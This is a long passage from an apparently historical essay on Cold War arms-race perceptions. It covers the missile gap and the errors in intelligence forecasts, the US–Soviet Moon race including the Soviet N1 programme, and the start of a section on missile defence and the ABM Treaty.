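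The danger therefore depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. With ten, it could destroy several cities but would suffer terrible retaliation. A Soviet leader who had enough missiles to hit every SAC base might hope to escape that retaliation. American analysts thought about 100 would be enough, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. So a large enough lead could plausibly have been decisive, at least for a few years.

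Besides building more missiles, the United States could reduce the importance of a Soviet lead by making its own weapons harder to destroy. SAC could spread its bombers over more bases, keep some in the air or put them in hardened shelters. The Navy was developing missiles for submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter had studied the danger to the bombers. The Air Force adopted dispersal and airborne patrols, which gave it reasons to ask for more bombers, but resisted the shelters.

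### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and added guesses about factory space, labour shifts and a second plant. By 1956, official estimates held that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Edward Proctor, a CIA economist, and his staff then studied the bombers' tail numbers in photographs. The Air Force believed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the last digit never went above 4, which suggested batches of five and about half the output the Air Force had assumed.

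The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which set off a contest in spaceflight. In November American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Kaplan argues that the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles. Analysts had started from the number of American targets they thought the Soviet Union wanted to hit, and that number had not changed.

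The same month, a committee under the lawyer Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report, after Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians. The Gaither Report warned that SAC could soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack and called for much higher spending on missiles and shelters. The Washington Post described its contents shortly afterward. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that promoting the report suited the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960. The committee's members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

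Over the next three years most agencies lowered their forecasts, and the agencies disagreed more and more openly. The figures below come mainly from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history that was secret for decades, and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of forecast | Who made it | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
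|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
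| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy's August 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was the lowest of that year, but its figure for mid-1961 was still more than twelve times too high. The August estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter judge that it increased the uncertainty.

### What the satellites showed

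From 1956 the United States photographed parts of the Soviet Union from the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet. The photographs showed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan but no missiles deployed anywhere else. In early 1960 a group of analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen such a workforce. The Air Force replied that the missiles were in places the U-2 had not covered.

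Inlow told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that the equivalent of only ten to twelve full-time analysts were working on Soviet ICBM deployment. They could not work through all the material the agencies already had, but he thought even doubling or tripling their number would probably do little to speed progress over the next year. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 whose targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

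Satellites replaced the U-2 flights in the summer of 1960. In August the first successful Corona mission returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. A mission in December took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax, but that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The agencies remained cautious. In an annex to the June estimate, the CIA (1961) conceded that the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

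Clearer photographs that summer changed most analysts' minds. They could now recognise launch sites under construction and rule out many of the places they had suspected. The declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1961), dated 21 September, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, though the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas. They thought that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and to press on with a smaller model. The Soviet Union did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

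Some accounts give a count of four ICBMs, but the September 1961 estimate did not put the Soviet force at four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who was working in the Pentagon at the time, for the claim that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs" at Plesetsk. The American Prospect (1994) printed the same figure more than twenty years before the memoir. The Bulletin has the right year but does not say which estimate it means, and in June 1961 most agencies still believed the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, the agencies thought Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers, or four or more, but they had not confirmed that it had any. Navy intelligence thought the evidence pointed against ICBMs there.

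Ellsberg may have heard the figure in conversation, or it may come from a later count. It agrees with the later analysis in Parkinson and Potter, which gives four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. So he was right about how weak the Soviet force was, but the agencies were less sure of it in September 1961 than his account suggests.

### Why the error lasted

Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, American analysts assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. They had no evidence that it had decided not to. But an expert panel that had expected 30 to 40 tests by August 1959 found only 25 and concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. Until January 1960, American officials tended to present what Soviet factories could produce as a forecast. When the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, announced that the new figures showed what the Soviet Union would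 probably do, senators suspected that he had changed the method to hide the danger.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". The bluff was useful for a while, but it also helped the Americans who wanted to build far more missiles than the Soviet Union had.

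The Air Force had an interest in high forecasts, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. Officers in SAC's intelligence branch claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests, and an investigation found nothing to support a higher number. Lanphier then pointed out that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so if the CIA's count was right, the Soviet Union could not have the 100 missiles forecast for the next year or two.

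But the Army and Navy also had an interest in the forecasts because they competed with the Air Force for money, so other agencies discounted their low numbers. The head of Navy intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The most accurate American forecasts came from people whose judgment others had fair reasons to doubt. British intelligence had nearly the same raw information as the Americans but made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, though it did poorly on medium-range missiles. This suggests the analysts' assumptions mattered at least as much as the lack of evidence.

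Secrecy kept the disagreement over Soviet missile numbers from people who might have learned from it. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND, whose analysts then saw only the Air Force's figures. They tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500 and thought this was cautious, not knowing that the Army and Navy expected 50. Senators did not know about the U-2, so Democrats thought officials who denied the gap were foolish or dishonest.

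In October 1960 Senator John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. He had received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, but Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that the agencies had no definitive proof that he was wrong until late 1961. Kennedy's claim is easier to defend than an invented one because he chose the most alarming of several official forecasts.

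### Eisenhower's doubts and Ellsberg's silence

Eisenhower distrusted the missile gap largely because he remembered the bomber gap. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of it. Goodpaster read the old estimates, talked to intelligence officers, and found that the forecasts had depended on false assumptions about a second bomber factory and production rates. After that Eisenhower felt able to resist demands for a much larger missile programme. In February 1958 he also approved the Corona satellites, which did more than anything else to settle whether the missile gap was real.

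Eisenhower could not win the public argument because his best evidence came from secret sources, the U-2 and a radar in Turkey. When Senator Symington wrote to him in August 1958 to warn that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, he could only answer that Symington's sources did not know everything. His evidence was also incomplete, partly because he stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. He did so because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. More flights might have shortened the dispute, but they could not have covered the whole country.

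Eisenhower's restraint probably kept the missile programme smaller than the Air Force and many senators wanted. But he had little influence on it after he left office in January 1961, because his successor had campaigned on the missile gap.

Ellsberg learned of the new estimate that September from a Pentagon colleague, although Ellsberg lacked the clearance to hear it. He told The Real News Network that he could not share it with RAND because he and his colleagues would have lost their access to secrets. His work had rested on the assumption, shared by RAND's analysts, that Soviet leaders would do everything they could to gain the power to destroy the United States. It now appeared that the Soviet Union could have built many missiles and had chosen not to. He later called his part in the missile sprint one of the greatest mistakes of his life.

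His silence probably changed little. Four days after the September estimate, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap, told readers of The Washington Post that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. Later that autumn Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, described American superiority in a public speech. People soon stopped taking the claim of a gap seriously, but the government was slower to consider what the small Soviet force implied about Soviet intentions. According to Ellsberg, the intelligence official Raymond Garthoff recalled that a study of the new estimates examined only whether the planned American forces were large enough, not whether they were too large.

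### Why the United States built 1,000 Minutemen

The largest part of the build-up was the Minuteman, a smaller, solid-fuel ICBM. Ellsberg says the Air Force wanted 10,000 and would not settle for fewer than 1,600. He recalls that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, could not justify more than about 400 but believed Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also remembers an economist advising Kennedy that the government could speed up or slow down Minuteman production to steady the economy. Ellsberg was recalling these events decades later, but his account fits the final number of about 1,000 missiles.

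Besides project momentum and politics, forecasts of Soviet missiles gave McNamara a reason to expand the US force. In September 1961 the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and they thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Because missiles take years to plan and build, McNamara had to compare his force with an estimate of the Soviet force in the late 1960s. The false missile gap had made it politically hard to refuse 1,000 missiles, but some expansion would have been easy to defend without it.

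Ellsberg thinks Khrushchev would very likely have agreed to a low limit on missiles, because he wanted to spend less on the military. The small Soviet deployment of 1961 is some evidence for this. But the Soviet Union was already building sites for its next ICBM, so it may only have been waiting for a better weapon. The United States could have learned more by proposing a limit, and was in a strong position to do so, with about forty ICBMs by Ellsberg's count.

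### Did the false gap bring missiles forward?

The Bulletin argues that the American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs, and so of a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning. The sprint as a whole may have done so, but the belief in a missile gap cannot have brought the first American ICBMs forward by as much as five years, because the sprint began in 1954, three years before Sputnik. By 1954, hydrogen bombs had become light enough to put on a rocket and powerful enough to make up for the rocket's inaccuracy.

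The first Atlas became operational in September 1959, less than two years after the first missile-gap estimate. If belief in the gap had saved five years, then without it the Atlas would have arrived in 1964, which would have required the programme to stall just as its missiles were beginning to fly. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before most Americans had heard of a gap, and it began urgent work on a second model in about 1958. Each country developed ICBMs partly out of fear of the other, so there was a real race to have the missile, even though the Soviet lead in deploying it was imaginary.

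The alarm did affect the weapons that came after the first missiles. Bird and Bird write that it led to new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. Without it, some of these weapons might have arrived a year or two later. It may have had a larger effect on how many missiles were built. If McNamara really thought that 400 Minutemen were enough, domestic political pressure accounts for up to 600 more, and the missile gap was one cause of that pressure.

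### Wohlstetter's test of the forecasts

After the missile gap, many critics of the Pentagon concluded that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so drove the arms race. Wohlstetter tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that covered little beyond launchers already under construction.

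He found 51 forecasts, most of which gave a low and a high figure. He compared the lows, the highs and the midpoints between them with what the Soviet Union deployed.

| Weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
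| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

The percentages overstate the forecasters' accuracy because each total included weapons the Soviet Union already had. After the forecasts, the Soviet ICBM force grew about three times as much as the midpoints implied, and the submarine missile force grew about twice as much. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs then, 570 by mid-1967 and 720 operational launchers that October, and it later overtook the United States.

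Wohlstetter suggests that embarrassment over the missile gap pushed officials to the opposite extreme. Many Americans had also come to believe that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Whenever the Soviet Union paused construction, perhaps because of winter weather or an upcoming new model, commentators announced that the build-up was levelling off.

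He turned to spending in *Rivals, But No "Race"*. In 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in its three peak years between 1956 and 1961, and fell to $6.77 billion in 1974. The explosive power of American strategic weapons peaked at about two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of strategic warheads, including those for air and missile defence, peaked in 1964 at about 30 per cent above the 1972 figure. The United States had added missiles but retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers and most of its air defences.

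This is strong evidence against a spiral of rising spending, but weaker evidence that there was no race, because the figures start with the high spending of 1956 to 1961, when the United States was paying for bombers, air defences and its first ICBMs at once. One would expect spending to fall after such a buildup. The number of offensive warheads rose by roughly half between about 1960 and 1972, although the average warhead became much less powerful. The two countries could still compete in accuracy and in the number of warheads on each missile while spending less.

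### The replies, and what the errors have in common

Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official in the late 1960s, argued the opposing case in 1975. He compared the two powers to apes on a treadmill and proposed that the United States hold back on some new weapons to see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. His argument does not depend on American officials having overestimated Soviet weapons, because two countries can waste money reacting to each other's real weapons.

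Wohlstetter's figures are still a problem for Warnke's argument, because the Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs after the United States stopped at about 1,000 Minutemen. Warnke's supporters could answer that the United States never really paused, since it began putting several warheads on each missile. Soviet planners would have had little reason to see a fixed number of launchers as restraint.

The test has limits. The 51 forecasts are not independent evidence, since the same department made them year after year about a single Soviet build-up. Wohlstetter scored only numbers of missiles and bombers, so his results would not show whether officials were too alarmed about the quality of Soviet weapons or about Soviet missile defences. He was also not a neutral judge, because his own work on the danger to SAC had fed the worries of the 1950s, although he says he always opposed measuring strength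 by bomber or missile gaps. Even with these limits, his results contradict the claim that officials invariably overestimated, because only two of the 51 forecasts had a midpoint above the true number.

Officials erred in both directions. They forecast far too many ICBMs for 1961 and too few for the years after 1965. During the missile gap itself, they overestimated ICBMs while greatly underestimating the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe. The same government had feared a German atomic bomb that did not exist, and was then surprised by how soon the Soviet Union had one. Routinely cutting alarming forecasts in half would therefore be a mistake.

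Self-interest explains only some of these errors. The Air Force made high forecasts and benefited from them. But the Defense Secretary also had a reason to exaggerate, since he used his forecasts to justify his budgets, yet he usually guessed too low. In both periods, American officials relied on a theory of what Soviet leaders wanted. Before 1961, most of them thought the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy the Strategic Air Command, and later many thought it wanted only a modest deterrent.

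Forecasts were much better when they relied on things analysts could see. Wohlstetter found that official estimates of missile launchers the Soviet Union had already started to build were on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarines. In September 1961, with photographs of several sites under construction, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They declined to forecast beyond that date, partly because they thought there was a good chance Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many they wanted.

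## The race to the Moon

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy set his country the goal of putting a person on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. The Soviet Union had no such plan until August 1964, when its government approved a landing programme. It never got its Moon rocket to work, and then denied for two decades that it had tried. Americans who doubted in 1963 that there was a race were therefore right, but one had begun by the end of 1964.

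### A deadline without a rival

Kennedy chose the Moon to repair American prestige. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". Soviet rockets were larger, so Kennedy needed a goal that would take long enough to reach for the United States to catch up.

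Soviet plans for the Moon had little influence on Kennedy's decision. An intelligence estimate in April 1961 gave 1969 as about the earliest date for a Soviet landing. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, which draws on declassified CIA papers, calls such dates guesses, because analysts assumed a Soviet lunar programme without evidence of one. Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, concludes that under Kennedy the United States "was racing only itself". He adds that Kennedy knew in 1961 that he lacked information about Soviet intentions, and thought the country had to be first whatever they were.

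At a private, recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy said "I'm not that interested in space" and argued that only beating the Soviet Union could justify spending so much so quickly. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled that Kennedy would have preferred a more useful project, such as removing salt from seawater, if it had been as dramatic. Apollo, the American Moon landing programme, therefore began as a hurried response to Soviet successes in orbit.

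### What doubters knew in 1963 and 1964

Soviet leaders paid little attention to Kennedy's announcement, and Nikita Khrushchev did not believe he was serious. Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet spacecraft designer, was developing a giant rocket called the N1, but the government had approved it in 1960 for various uses, from space stations to military satellites. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) reports that American news coverage persuaded Soviet officials in 1963 that Apollo was real. In July of that year Korolev put the Moon first among the N1's purposes, though he did not yet have permission to go there.

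That same month Bernard Lovell, the director of the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, returned from a tour of Soviet observatories. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him that the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed landing, at least for the time being. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a copy of a NASA history, lists Keldysh's reasons. Soviet scientists did not know how to protect cosmonauts from intense solar outbursts, saw no affordable way to launch enough equipment for a safe return, and thought robots could do the science sooner and more cheaply. Keldysh said the Soviet Union might revive the plan if someone solved these problems.

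Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, suspected a ploy to open American plans to international scrutiny. Kennedy told reporters on 17 July 1963 that the prediction that the Soviets were not going to the Moon "might be wrong a year from now". Khrushchev approved a landing exactly one year later.

Lovell had reported the Soviet position correctly, but that autumn Keldysh repudiated his report on the radio and Khrushchev denied having given up on the Moon. By February 1966 Lovell had changed his mind. He told a press conference that Russia was making an all-out drive to be first and might send people to the Moon within about a year, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Determined To Win Moon Race*.

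A CIA memorandum of April 1963 admitted that there was no proof of a race, but put the chances at "better than even" that the Soviets would try to land ahead of the Americans or close behind them. That summer the CIA analyst Sayre Stevens found no evidence of a Soviet landing programme in a report that his superiors did not publish. He tried again in 1964. By then satellites had photographed a huge new launch site at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, but work there was so unhurried that he thought a space station was the better explanation.

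Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, who ran the CIA's science directorate, had blocked both reports to protect Apollo. Wheelon did not remember stepping in, and said he would have urged caution because such a finding could change national policy. Stevens conceded that his evidence was inconclusive. He understood better what the Soviets were doing at the time, but the memorandum's forecast was more accurate, even though it rested mostly on an assumption.

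Some people outside the government also doubted the race. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, did not think the Soviets were making a substantial effort to land a man on the Moon. Other critics had objections that did not depend on Soviet plans. In his 1964 book *Moondoggle*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that a landing had little intrinsic value and distorted the priorities of science, as The Space Review recounts.

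### Kennedy's offer of a joint mission

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy surprised the United Nations General Assembly by proposing a "joint expedition to the moon". He had suggested the idea to Khrushchev twice in private in June 1961. His adviser Theodore Sorensen said that the United States had little to bargain with in 1961 but had roughly caught up by 1963. Relations had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis and the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and a joint mission was expected to save money.

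The proposal got into the speech rather casually. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* quotes the speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger, who wanted something dramatic to offer Moscow, thought "what the hell", and wrote it in. Two days before the speech, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy to choose between cooperating with the Soviets and using their effort to spur the American one. He wrote that "the pressure comes off" if the two countries cooperate.

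Soviet diplomats at the United Nations seemed delighted, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good" that day (Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*). In Moscow the government made no official comment and the press nearly ignored the offer. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been generally receptive. Sergei's account is the main evidence for Khrushchev's view, and historians have yet to examine Soviet files that may confirm or contradict it. Even after a friendly reply, there might have been a long wait for talks on a joint landing. Anatoly Blagonravov, the Soviet negotiator with NASA, had written that month that such talks should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon, which took until 1966.

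Congress reacted badly. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff he would as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". Kennedy assured another congressman, Albert Thomas, that a strong national programme and a readiness to cooperate supported each other. Thomas's subcommittee still came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. In December Congress forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

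By then Kennedy was dead. President Johnson renewed the offer at the United Nations on 2 December, but Kennedy's death had weakened the case for cooperation in Moscow, because Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson. The Soviet missile forces also strongly opposed working with the Americans. In the United States, Kennedy's death strengthened Apollo, which became a monument to him and was therefore protected from deep cuts for the next five years.

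A shared landing would probably have failed even if Kennedy had lived. Frye thought that combining the two countries' equipment would delay a landing until well into the 1970s and raise its cost. Robert Gilruth, who directed NASA's centre for human spaceflight, said, "I tremble at the thought of the integration problems." A looser deal, in which both sides shared data from robotic probes and the United States relaxed its deadline, seems more plausible. Its best chance would have been in the ten months between Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's decision, before the Soviet Union had a landing programme to defend.

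### The Soviet programme

Siddiqi found a draft of the decisive Soviet decree in a Moscow archive, which had declassified it in 2003. It is still unclear why, in the early summer of 1964, Korolev pressed for a Moon landing. One of his engineers thought the cause may have been an American test in May that put a dummy Apollo capsule into orbit. Korolev gathered allies, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin for just over an hour, and got his approval.

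The Soviet decree of 3 August 1964 called for a crewed flight around the Moon in 1966 and a landing in 1967 or 1968, about two years before Kennedy's deadline. It gave Soviet designers three to four years to achieve a landing, while Kennedy had given American engineers at least eight.

The decree divided the work between rivals. Vladimir Chelomey's design bureau got the flight around the Moon, using its own rocket, and Korolev's bureau got the landing, using the N1. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, had quarrelled with Korolev over the N1 and took no direct part in the landing project. Chelomey lost his patron when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Korolev took over the flight around the Moon a year later, but he died in January 1966. The armed forces opposed the landing because of its cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J*.

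The Soviet Moon programme was short of money from the start. The decree set aside 1.23 billion rubles for all work on the Moon up to 1970, including 700 million for the landing. By January 1973 the landing programme alone had cost 2.4 billion rubles, more than three times the plan, though over a longer period. Siddiqi says that costs nearly doubled, but he compares the 2.4 billion with the budget for all the lunar projects. At his very rough rate of three dollars to the ruble, the Soviet landing programme cost about $7.2 billion, compared with about $20 billion for Apollo.

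The N1 had 30 engines in its first stage, and all four of its launches failed. The details below come mainly from *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990).

| Launch | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out in the tail, and all the engines shut down after about a minute |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket exploded at launch and wrecked the pad |
| June 1971 | The rocket went into a spin seconds after lift-off and crashed |
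| 23 November 1972 | A fire destroyed control of the rocket after about 107 seconds |

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon less than three weeks after the N1's second failure. The Soviet programme went on for another five years, and its spending rose sharply after 1970. The Soviets could no longer be first, so this continued work was project momentum. The designers had two improved rockets ready in 1974, when Glushko took charge of Korolev's old bureau and cancelled the N1.

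### What intelligence showed, and the denial

American analysts predicted the result of the race better than they understood Soviet aims. In January 1965, five months after the secret decree, they wrote that landing ahead of Apollo "probably is not a Soviet objective". They reasoned that a serious competitor would have started years earlier and be building faster. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)* shows that they repeated this judgment in 1967 and in April 1968, when they expected a Soviet landing in late 1971 or 1972.

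Construction was slow because of a late start, too little money and quarrels between designers. Satellite photographs showed the building site but could not reveal the quarrels. The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968* notes that a long CIA report of December 1964 mentioned Korolev only once, almost in passing. As with Soviet missiles, the analysts assessed visible construction well but were less good at judging what the leaders wanted.

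Historians disagree about whether news of the Soviet rocket hurried Apollo. The 1990 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine says the news led NASA to speed up its schedule and send Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, written after many more papers had been declassified, finds no evidence in NASA's files that intelligence changed the schedule. The intelligence did help with funding. James Webb, the head of NASA, spoke of the giant Soviet rocket at budget hearings in 1966, 1967 and 1968. The Space Review article also argues that knowing the Soviets were behind let NASA avoid reckless risks.

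After Apollo 11, Soviet officials said their country had never planned to send anyone to the Moon. Many Americans believed them, including the television newsreader Walter Cronkite. The space writer James Oberg, quoted in The Space Review, thought the story suited people of very different views. The left could call Apollo a waste, the right could call the Soviets too backward to compete, and scientists who preferred robots could say the astronauts had been unnecessary.

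The denial was disproved in November 1989, when scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology photographed a Soviet lunar lander at the Moscow Aviation Institute, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Raced to Land on Moon, Photos Reveal*. Soviet public statements had been misleading both in 1963, when Khrushchev claimed a landing project that his government had not approved, and after 1969, when his successors denied one that it had approved. What Keldysh told Lovell in private was true, but only for a short time.

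### What a president could change

Lovell could carry a message from Moscow, but he could not test it or offer anything in return. Wiesner saw the president regularly and campaigned hard against NASA's chosen landing method, but Kennedy sided with Webb. Kennedy could set the goal, ask Congress for billions of dollars, and propose to the Soviet government that they stop competing. When he wanted to make that offer, he asked Webb to keep NASA's officials from undercutting it, and Webb ordered them not to comment.

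Kennedy had a large influence over the start of the race. President Eisenhower had thought that feats in space mattered little to American leadership. Another president might have answered Gagarin's flight with a bigger space programme, but not necessarily with a Moon landing by a set date. The date also shaped the Soviet programme, since Korolev's schedule was designed to beat it. Without Apollo, the N1 might well have launched space stations instead.

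Kennedy had much less power to turn the contest into a joint project. He needed Khrushchev's agreement and then money from Congress, and he had not prepared Congress for the idea. He had also spent two years telling the public that the country had to win.

### The four tests at three dates

| Test | 1961 | 1963 | After August 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both sides pursue the same goal? | No | No, though Korolev wanted to | Yes |
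| Did each speed up because of the other? | Only the United States | Mainly the United States | The Soviet Union clearly did; for Apollo, the rival helped more with money than with speed |
| Did finishing first matter? | Yes, for prestige | Yes, for prestige | Yes, until July 1969 |
| Would the work have gone slower without the rival? | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in the Soviet Union; probably only a little in the United States |

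The contest passes all four tests only after August 1964, and even then it is doubtful whether the American side meets the fourth. In 1961 and 1963 the contest fails the first two tests because only one side was racing.

Some direct evidence on the fourth test comes from 1963. According to Apollo Explorer, the rumour that the Soviets had dropped out led to substantial cuts in NASA's budget, which Kennedy's officials could not reverse. The rumour was not the only cause, since Kennedy's own offer of a joint mission had also reduced support for Apollo. But Apollo lost money when the Soviets seemed to have dropped out, as one would expect if competition with them had been keeping the programme going.

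The Soviet Union had not approved a Moon landing in the spring of 1964, but it did so by secret decree that August. Even a thorough American investigation that spring would have been out of date within months. The decree changed nothing that a satellite could photograph that summer, and the first N1 Moon rocket did not appear on its launch pad in American pictures until December 1967.

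## Missile defence: scientists who helped to hold back a race

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to a token defence against long-range missiles. Scientists in both countries had pressed for such a limit for years, but they did not stop either country from continuing to add missiles with several warheads after the treaty. In the 1980s Soviet scientists told their government that it had little to fear in the near future from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defence partly in space.

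### Why a defence can lead to more missiles

Both countries relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, so each had to be sure that enough of its missiles would get through. Suppose a country wants 100 warheads to reach their targets after a surprise attack, and expects a third of its missiles to survive. With one warhead on each missile, it needs 300 missiles. If its rival builds a defence that can stop half of the incoming warheads, the country needs 600 missiles, and if the defence can stop three-quarters, it needs 1,200. Instead of building 1,200, it could keep the 300 missiles and put four warheads on each.

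Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, analysed the same problem by estimating deaths. He estimated that if the United States spent $10 billion on a defence and the Soviet Union did not respond, a war that began with an American strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans. He thought Soviet leaders would have to restore their ability to kill about 80 million Americans, and that the United States would then have to expand both its defence and its missile force.

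Opponents of missile defence usually say that it does not work, so their critics reasonably ask why it would provoke anyone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answers that defence officials plan for the worst case, because they have to guess how good the rival's defence will be by the time their own new missiles are ready. In the example above, a defence that would stop nothing still leads to 900 extra missiles if planners fear that it might stop three-quarters of the warheads.

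President Lyndon Johnson heard this argument from his science advisers in January 1967. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, a record of the meeting, Jerome Wiesner said he had spent much of his career on defensive systems and now believed the offence would always overcome them. He also predicted the United States would "certainly overbuild" in response to Soviet defences. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, told him an effective defence was not feasible.

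### McNamara and Kosygin at Glassboro

The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow. In March 1967 American officials told their allies that its interceptor was less advanced than the American one and that the irregular pace of the work suggested technical trouble (*NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967*).

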